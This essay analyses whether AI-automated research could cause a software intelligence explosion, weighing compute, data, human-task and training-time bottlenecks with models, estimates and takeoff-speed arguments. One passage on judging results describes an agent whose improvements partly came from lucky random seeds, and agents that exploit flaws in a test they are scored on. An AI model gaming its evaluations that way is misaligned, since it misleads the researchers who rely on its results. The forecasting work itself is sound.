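The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the intelligence of self-improving systems to grow faster and faster for long enough to far exceed human intelligence. Such growth would be extraordinary, so he wants correspondingly strong evidence for it.

He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas become harder to find, as has happened with chips. Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow progress however clever the researchers are. And intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that produce it. In tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

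The argument from harder ideas is weaker than it looks, because chip research became at least 18 times less productive per researcher while *r* was around 5. To show that AI progress would slow down, Thorstad would need evidence that the difficulty of AI research increases faster than an automated workforce could grow.

The argument from linear gains has a similar gap. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But if each point added 15 percent to research effort, 4.5 points would nearly double it, and effort would keep up with *A*. A slowly rising score is therefore compatible with a strong feedback loop. The strength of the loop depends on how much more research a system can do with each extra point, so the estimate of 9 percent supports Thorstad better here than the shape of the curve does.

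His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Good and Chalmers had no measurements of *r*. We now have some, but corrections that reasonable people disagree about can move them from well below 1 to well above it. They also cover only AI systems less capable than human researchers, and *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson may be right that there is no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability, but that doesn't establish that *r* will still be above 1 when AI systems take over the research.

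Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that an explosion is the default outcome, and weaker against the claim that one might happen. Superintelligence doesn't require growth that accelerates forever. In the faster of the two worked cases, *r* has to stay above 1 for only 17 months to make software 512 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to get from general AI to superintelligence.

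## Test whether computing power or data would limit progress

In the faster of those two cases, software becomes 512 times as efficient and the automated workforce grows in proportion, but the company never buys another chip, so all the new researchers have to test their ideas on the same machines. If they spend most of their time waiting for experiments, progress could stall long before superintelligence.

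### What companies spend on experiments

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a language model will help. They usually have to compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it. Even changes that pass this test don't combine predictably. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of well-known improvements one at a time, multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

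This kind of work takes up most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. It based the estimate on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, which were $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was a charge spread over several years, and Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. The final runs for released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 cost only about $500 million. Even if OpenAI spent $1 billion rather than $2 billion on research compute, the final runs would be only about an eighth of the total.

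Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings give their spending on research compute. Final runs took about 12 percent of that spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These figures are also shares of money, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

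A company that ran short of compute for experiments could not free up much more. In 2024, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on experiments and related work, and another $1.8 billion on running finished models. If it had stopped running those models, cancelled every final training run and put the savings into experiments and related work, its spending on them would have risen by about half, to $6.8 billion.

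### How scarce chips could cap the speed of research

The budgets show that companies value experiments, but they don't show how well extra researchers could make up for a shortage of them. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists build it into a production function, a formula that gives the output from the inputs. With equal weights, the version with a constant σ is:

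$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*R* is research effort, *E* is experimental compute, and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. All three start at 1. Suppose *E* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit:

1. If σ is below 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows.
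2. Only the ½ from the compute term remains inside the brackets.
3. *R* therefore approaches 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> and can't exceed it.

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and research speeds up at most 2 times. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 4, and the ceiling is 16 times. (This assumes that λ is 1. Duplicated effort would lower the ceilings.)

| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
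|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

When σ is near 1, small changes in it greatly change the ceiling on research speed, but a very high ceiling can be irrelevant if research stays far below it. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original speed, yet a thousandfold increase in labour makes research only 17 times faster.

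The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If compute supplies two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the ceiling drops to 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and to about 5 at σ = 0.8. If it supplies one third, the ceilings are 3 and 81.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. In one of his cases, with σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems would speed up software progress about 30 times. Economists would call this a bottleneck, but a year of progress would still take only about 12 days. A maximum speedup of 2 times would be too small to count as an explosion.

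### What companies' choices reveal about σ

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company uses more than one percent more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by one percent, σ is above 1. If it hardly changes its compute per employee, σ is close to zero.

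The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where those exist and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rent for the chips each company was probably using.

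Whitfill and Wu ran two versions of the analysis. In one, the input to research is raw compute, so ten times as much compute allows ten times as much experimenting. In the other, the input is the number of experiments the company can run on models nearly as large as its best ones. In that version, ten times as much compute allows no more experiments if the best models have also become ten times as large.

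| Data used | σ if raw compute matters | σ if near-frontier experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers. A σ of 2.58 means labour can easily replace compute. The other estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

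Both versions describe the same purchases. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while its price fell, which looks like switching to the cheaper input. But their best models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. On that view, compute's share of spending grew because companies couldn't do without these experiments, even as they became more expensive.

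Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They consider the data for raw compute somewhat better. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate of σ, and it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Neither number is very reliable. Even the optimistic version falls below 1, to 0.89, with the different price measure in the last row, although the ceiling would still be about 300 at that value. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio varies between companies. Denain and Wu's figures imply that other research compute cost about nine times as much as final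 runs at OpenAI, but only about three and a half times as much at MiniMax.

The model is more useful than the estimates. For growth that accelerates without end, it gives three conditions, which in the notation used here are:

- If σ is above 1, *r* must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so research would have to get easier as software improves.

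Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. But superintelligence needs only a finite amount of progress, and a σ just below 1 might allow enough.

### Ways round a shortage of compute

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, suggest several ways around the limit. The most important are running experiments that need less computing power and extrapolating better from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu add that researchers could choose and design their experiments more carefully.

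Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If experiments of today's size remain useful, labour and the number of experiments both double whenever *A* doubles. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

Whitfill and Wu object that better software also improves the models that the experiments are supposed to inform. Suppose the company uses the doubled efficiency to train a model with twice the effective compute. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, each one also needs twice the effective compute, so the company can run only as many as before.

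In an intermediate case, the effective compute of a useful experiment could grow with the square root of the best model's effective compute. When *A* quadruples, each experiment must then be twice as large, so the company can run twice as many. If σ is near zero, research effort only doubles, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 2, while Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 extends well above it.

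If researchers can learn what they need from training runs a thousandth the size of the best model's, they can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power, though extrapolating from small runs to large ones has a mixed record. Companies already use this shortcut, so it doesn't raise the current limit on the number of experiments. Automated researchers would have to find better shortcuts. If they could learn as much from runs a tenth the size of those used now, they could do ten times as many.

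Results from small experiments sometimes carry over to large models. The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it in models thousands of times as large. But small experiments can also mislead. An influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data was based partly on runs that were too small. The rule was nearly right at those sizes, but its error grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer still following it at the scale of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling.

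Choosing better experiments helps only up to a limit. If one experiment in ten produces something useful, even perfect foresight would give only ten times as many useful results from the same chips. Current systems are far from perfect foresight. In Anthropic's test, Claude improved on most of the researchers' bad decisions but on only about a fifth of their good ones.

Still, one-off gains multiply. A tenfold gain from better extrapolation and another from better choices would together raise a ceiling from 2 to 200. Nobody has shown that gains of this size are available, but if they are, a low σ is less of an obstacle.

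### Software gains that need larger training runs

A shortage of training compute could stop progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient for small models trained to a modest standard, and 29 times as efficient for a stricter standard, which takes more compute. Extending the trend gives an advantage of 77 times at 2017 compute levels and several hundred times at 2023 levels.

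Increasing the advantage required only more computing power, not new ideas. By this reconstruction, the switches to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of both depends on scale. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

So some of what analysts measure as growth in *A* is really a result of growth in compute. With a fixed stock of chips, it would stop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which *C* is capability and *T* is training compute:

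$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing. The automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms for ever larger training runs, but the company couldn't carry out those runs.

They might not even find the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change that helps a lot at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful at small scale. A company whose compute has stopped growing would have no way to discover the change's value.

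Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they had, as university researchers already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since its contributors achieved a 31-fold speed-up on the same eight chips in under two years. But that figure includes better use of the hardware, and early gains on an unoptimized program tend to be the easiest. Progress up to 2023 gives the reply less support. Many researchers were working with little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, of the changes they tested, those that help equally at any scale produced a total gain of less than tenfold.

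The study's own evidence is also an extrapolation from small experiments. The largest model in its scaling tests had 29 million parameters, and the trends were extended to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly what a typical notable model took to train in 2023. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the gap. And the study leaves out reinforcement learning and most other post-training, which have produced much of the recent progress. Still, if compute stopped growing, software progress would probably slow, perhaps by a lot. It would stop completely only if something close to the extreme formula were true, and there is little evidence that it is.

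In practice, compute is still growing. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These results are therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion from software alone, but they provide much less evidence about one that happens while companies are still adding chips.

### Whether data would run out

Better models may also need more training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

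How much text a software explosion would need depends on the kind of progress. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so the data grows with the square root of compute. If making software 512 times as efficient had the same effect as using 512 times as many chips, the best model would need about 23 times as much text. But according to a 2024 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it lets models learn more from each piece of text. In that case, the need for text would grow much more slowly.

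In programming and mathematics, a model can also produce its own training data, because post-training can reward it for solutions that pass a program's checks. This method needs problems and a reliable checker but no human solutions, so it can continue after the model surpasses people at solving them.

Generating training examples this way takes computing power. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the company has to run about a hundred attempts to get one good example. So where answers can be checked automatically, companies can partly make up for a shortage of data with more computing power, but the limits on computing power described above still apply.

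In much of AI research, agents can quickly test a change by running the program and seeing whether training got faster. In fields such as biology, feedback often has to come from the physical world, which makes it slower, noisier and more expensive. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI systems from improving at AI research than at other kinds of work.

The researcher Beren Millidge has made a stronger claim, that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". According to Cunningham and colleagues, this includes both better filtering of pretraining text and companies' heavy spending on post-training data. If Millidge is right, automated researchers who improved only algorithms and code would speed up the smaller part of software progress.

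The evidence from pretraining up to 2023 is against the claim. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. The creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about 11 percent of the total 22,000-fold gain, and a factor of ten is about 23 percent. The claim is more plausible for the years since, because post-training has become much more important.

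Even then, progress through data needn't be slow. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering data gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems could help produce post-training data. If these systems learned to write good problems and reliable checkers, they could take over the work of making data. But if good data still depended on human experts, the experts' time would limit progress, however many automated researchers a company had.

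### An experiment that would measure the compute limit

Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of labour and experimental compute, which would be the most direct way to measure σ. They suggest using AI systems for the labour to cut costs, which would also allow much larger differences in labour between teams. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.7 times as fast at σ = 0.8 and 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are about 8 and 32.

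Some teams should get more agents, some more compute, and some more of both. The last group is needed to tell whether a lack of compute is limiting the extra agents. They might instead achieve little because they duplicate each other's work, in which case extra compute wouldn't help them much.

The experiment would also need agents that are good enough at research, or it would measure their weaknesses more than the limits of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun with larger and larger budgets, which covered both their experiments and the cost of running the agents. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. More money would have bought more chips, so it is more likely that they had run out of good ideas.

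Measuring σ at one model size would still not show whether experiments must get larger as the best models do. To test this, a company could try a hundred proposed improvements at several model sizes, up to that of its best model, and find the smallest size at which the results reliably predict which improvements work in the best model. It would then repeat the test with the next generation of models. Whitfill and Wu's optimistic version would be closer to the truth if the smallest reliable size stayed the same, and their pessimistic version would be closer if it grew in proportion to the best model.

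In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for similar studies, including randomised compute budgets and tests at different scales. Running the hundred tests at full size would be very expensive. But developers already do smaller runs to prepare for each large one. A company that kept the results could compare its predictions with the outcomes across several generations of models, at little cost beyond staff time.

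## Identify the research tasks that stay with humans

A company with plenty of chips and data might still have to wait for its human researchers. Suppose it has 100 of them, and its research consists of ten equally large tasks with ten people on each. AI takes over nine tasks and does them almost instantly. All 100 people can then work on the tenth task, which goes ten times as fast. If every result needs all ten tasks, research as a whole also goes ten times as fast. Better AI can't speed up the research further until AI can do the tenth task too.

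The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this problem for a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over more and more of the tasks in production, and people move to the rest. If more of one task can't fully make up for less of another, the automated tasks become cheap and the human ones take up a growing share of costs. Growth then depends mostly on the tasks that improve slowly, a result economists call the Baumol effect.

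The same reasoning applies to research. Jones (2025) finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field, from cancer treatment to software design, depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### How far a few human tasks limit the whole

The example with ten tasks is an extreme case, because extra work on nine of them does nothing to make up for a shortage of the tenth. In other words, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is zero. Usually there is some give. If people have too little time to choose the best experiment, for instance, agents might run three plausible ones instead. With α for the share of tasks that AI can do, the most that research can speed up is:

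$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, this ceiling is 10 times the original speed at σ = 0 and 100 times at σ = 0.5.

Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited AI labour. The table shows how fast research would go with limited AI labour, relative to the human staff alone, if σ is 0.5 and nobody duplicates work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
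|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundred times more AI labour barely helps, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent also barely helps when AI labour is only 10 times the human staff, because the company still has only 11 times its original labour in total.

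### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

The formulas behind the table come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which applies the task model to AI research. Tadepalli distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of computing power provides on those tasks.

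The law of progress doesn't make this distinction because it treats research effort, *R*, as a single number. Enough weak researchers can therefore always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the law of progress, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. In the task model, a task that none of the students can do remains undone however many of them there are, and the same is true for copies of a weak AI model.

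Tadepalli only partly solves the problem. Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so an AI system that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. This assumption is more plausible for writing test code than for choosing a research direction.

Whether progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, with no new staff, depends on two versions of *r*:

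1. Suppose cumulative research effort doubles.
2. Efficiency then doubles *r*<sub>E</sub> times (the efficiency returns), and the AI labour that the company can run grows with it.
3. AI also learns to do more tasks, so the ceiling that the human tasks impose doubles *r*<sub>C</sub> times (the capability returns).
4. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the slower of the two. It has to more than double for progress to accelerate, so both *r*<sub>E</sub> and *r*<sub>C</sub> must be above 1.

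If *r*<sub>E</sub> were 2 and *r*<sub>C</sub> were 0.5, for example, each round would quadruple the AI labour but raise the ceiling by only about 40 percent. Progress might speed up for a while, but it would slow once research got close to the ceiling.

Progress can keep accelerating in this model even though AI never does all the research, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough, say from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the share stopped shrinking at 1 percent, research could still become up to 100 times as fast at σ = 0, or up to 10,000 times as fast at σ = 0.5. So a task that stays with humans forever would rule out endless acceleration, but it might not prevent superintelligence.

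### Tadepalli's estimates

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Since running costs matter more here than training costs, half of the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which improves 3.2-fold a year after removing gains from hardware. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half. The result is efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for staff. In continuous growth rates:

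$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers them from METR's time horizon:

1. A task's length for a human expert stands for its difficulty. A model with a four-hour horizon can do every shorter task and no longer one.
2. In METR's task collection, the amount of work in tasks above a given length falls by about 60 percent when that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
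3. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but only 46 percent of that growth came from better software. The rest came from more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion can't count on.

The calculation is:

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

Here 1.31 describes how quickly longer tasks become rare, 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon, and 0.61 is σ. Tadepalli's figure is 3.45, and the small difference probably comes from rounding.

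Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, *r*<sub>E</sub> | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, *r*<sub>C</sub> | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Progress accelerated in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, efficiency was the only factor that improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all the other inputs would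 remove 24 percent.

The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that small changes in method can move them above or below it. One of the four efficiency estimates counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, and it is far lower than the others. Excluding it raises *r*<sub>E</sub> to about 1.26. If research effort includes experimental compute as well as staff, *r*<sub>E</sub> falls to 0.8. With both changes, it is about 0.94.

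The estimate of capability returns has a wider margin but rests on weaker evidence. The 60 percent figure comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and *r*<sub>C</sub> falls to about 1.4, or below 1 if σ is also close to zero.

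A more serious problem is that a task's length is not the same as its difficulty. A researcher may choose a question in an afternoon, but that choice may be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks average 3.2 on its own 16-point messiness scale, and none scores above 8. If the work that stays with people is messy rather than long, the time horizon could keep doubling while the human share hardly shrinks. The true capability returns could then be well below 3.45, and efficiency might not be the main limit.

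The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, and includes only the chips that run automated researchers. This makes acceleration look easier than it would be if experiments were scarce. Another omission makes acceleration look harder. When AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model treats this only as higher efficiency on that task, so it can't represent an explosion that comes from superhuman judgement. And because some tasks always stay with people in the model, it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

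### Temporary spurts

AI may also be good at improving some parts of the software but not others, which would cause the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In the earlier example of two equally costly parts of training, of which AI can improve only one, *A* could at most double. Most of that gain would come early. Making that part ten times as efficient would raise *A* 1.8-fold, and another tenfold improvement would bring the total gain to only 1.98-fold.

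A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical top speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement costs little, such as making a finished model run faster. It should help less with new model designs, which need expensive training runs to test.

#### The apple-picking model

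Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. If *q* is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, and *h* and *a* are the amounts of human and agent work in suitable units, then:

$$\text{share not yet found} = q\,e^{-(h+a)} + (1-q)\,e^{-h}$$

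Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, 40 of them within the agents' reach, and people have already found half of those 40 and half of the other 60. The agents quickly find the remaining 20 within their reach. More agent work then achieves nothing, and people have to find the other 30. With the same effort as before, people find the same fraction of what is left. So progress jumps, then continues at its old pace until a better model can find improvements that these agents can't.

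Evidence from early 2026 is fairly consistent with this. Karpathy had an agent work for two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gave a gain of about 11 percent. He called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements from AI systems each cut the training time by about 1 percent, while Muon, a human invention, cut it by 21 percent. The gains from AI can still be valuable. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster.

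Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could do between a week and a month of a professional's work. Running the agents twice doesn't produce twice as much. Later AI models can presumably do more, but that alone doesn't refute the apple-picking model, which predicts a jump with each better AI model.

A series of jumps could also become self-sustaining, but only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows. If the next useful step were an entirely new model design, the agents might be stuck until people found it.

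It would be hard to tell repeated jumps from steady acceleration. Companies release new models every few months, and each human discovery can give agents new opportunities, so progress may look smooth. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits either pattern.

### A gradual start can still end fast

AI that does only part of the work can already speed up research, so some acceleration should come before full automation. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument. He expected that before anyone built general AI, someone would build a slightly worse version that would already transform the world. He therefore thought a continuous acceleration was more likely than a sudden breakthrough by a small group.

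Christiano also gave a way to check this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

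World output is an awkward measure of how gradually AI improves. If companies automate AI research before most other work, AI could pass through every intermediate level of ability while the rest of the economy barely changes. Christiano's prediction could then fail even though he was right that weaker versions come first. Evidence from inside Anthropic supports that claim, because progress there sped up while people still did much of the research.

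But a gradual start doesn't guarantee a slow finish. As *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains, early AI systems speed up research a little, while later ones do most of the work, so the last stages take much less time than the first. Suppose there are four stages between today's AI and full automation, and each would take human researchers two years:

| Stage | Speed-up from AI | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
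| First | 1.2 times | 20 months |
| Second | 2 times | 12 months |
| Third | 5 times | 4.8 months |
| Fourth | 20 times | 1.2 months |

The whole process takes 38 months instead of 96. The last stage takes about five weeks, even though no single invention causes a jump. Someone who expected every stage to take as long as the first would have very little time to react.

*Foom and Doom 1* challenges the gradual view more directly. It argues that a smooth takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of further work, and that no such bottleneck is apparent. However, the essay is mainly about a future kind of AI that would work more like the human brain. For language models, the tasks that stay with people are an obvious candidate, since these models are now very good at programming but still much less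 reliable at other parts of research. If the models fail at those tasks for one shared reason, such as an inability to learn from experience on the job, a single discovery might remove all the tasks from human hands at once. If there are many separate reasons, the human share will probably shrink more gradually.

### Which tasks look hardest

Published tests have found that debugging is one of AI's weak points. A training run could fail because of the data, the code, the hardware or the idea itself, and finding the cause often takes knowledge that nobody wrote down. But success is fairly easy to measure, because the program usually works once someone has found the fault, so developers can train models to debug. Debugging therefore seems unlikely to stay with people for long.

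Judging results is harder to automate because a good score can be misleading. Some of the successful changes Karpathy's agent made were to the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of a training run. A lucky seed can improve one run, but there is no reason to expect it to improve a different model. It is much harder to notice when a method works only because it exploits a flaw in the test, and an agent rewarded for its score on that test has no reason to look for the flaw. Developers can have a second AI system check the first, but it may miss the same mistakes.

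Choosing research questions may stay with people longest. A researcher may not find out for months whether a direction was worth pursuing, and never learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced, so AI has few clear examples to train on. The evidence on how well AI can do this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. They also cite a study that followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In Anthropic's test, Claude rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions.

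Trying more ideas could partly make up for poor choices, but only if the company can run the experiments. *You can't skip exploration* points out that arbitrary data aren't much use, and that researchers have to look for observations they can learn something new from. When chips are scarce, agents that choose experiments poorly will waste many of them. This makes good choices more valuable, and extra AI labour a worse substitute for the people who make them.

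Those people could be scarcer than the task model suggests. Tadepalli assumes that any researcher can move to any task that AI can't do. But a company that automates its programming can't make all its programmers as good at research as Alec Radford. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks and σ is zero, as in the example with ten tasks. If all the researchers can move to the remaining work, research can go ten times as fast. If only a fifth of them can do that work, research can go at most twice as fast.

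## Work out how long each round takes and where improvement stops

Even if AI took over all the human research tasks, the company would still have to wait for its computers to train each better model before using it for research. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. They think these runs are probably the most important of the slow steps in AI research, but they know of no direct evidence on how much such steps would hold progress back.

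*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that AI research contains many loops of improvement, and that the time one round takes (the generation time) differs greatly between them. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. A better pretraining method takes months to bring benefits, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

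### What takes time in one round

A round begins with thinking and programming, then goes through experiments, the main training run, post-training, and evaluation and safety tests. Deployment adds little time, because a company can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately. The made-up numbers below illustrate what faster thinking would and wouldn't change.

| Stage | Human researchers | AI researchers that think 30 times as fast | The same, with computation 4 times as fast |
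|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and programming | 12 weeks | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experiments | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Main training run | 13 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Post-training | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Evaluation and safety tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole round | 40 weeks | 28 | 10 |

Thinking 30 times as fast makes the round only 1.4 times as fast. In practice the stages overlap, since researchers keep working while a model trains, but that model still can't include much of what they learn in the meantime.

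More copies of the AI researchers might not shorten the thinking stage at all. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so only faster thinking helps. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in a few days, while a hundred systems at human speed would still need the year. That claim is probably too strong, because several researchers can follow different leads and keep the best one, even if they can't all take the next step at once.

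Evaluation takes up a large part of each round once everything else is fast, but it limits progress only if the company chooses not to skip it. Davidson and Houlden assume no delays for safety checks, legal advice or people trying to understand what has happened.

### Shorter training runs

In July 2025, Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. It expected the growth to end around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029, because runs longer than about nine months would not make economic sense.

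A simple calculation shows why very long runs are a bad idea. Suppose a company needs a model by a certain date, and the model has to use the software available when its training starts. A longer run gives the model more computing time, but it also has to start earlier, with worse software. If *A* doubles every *D* months, a run of *ℓ* months gives:

$$\text{effective compute} \propto \ell \times 2^{-\ell/D}$$

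This is greatest when *ℓ* = *D*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. The best length is almost nine months if software doubles every six months, and about six weeks if it doubles every month. So faster progress would give companies a reason to choose shorter runs.

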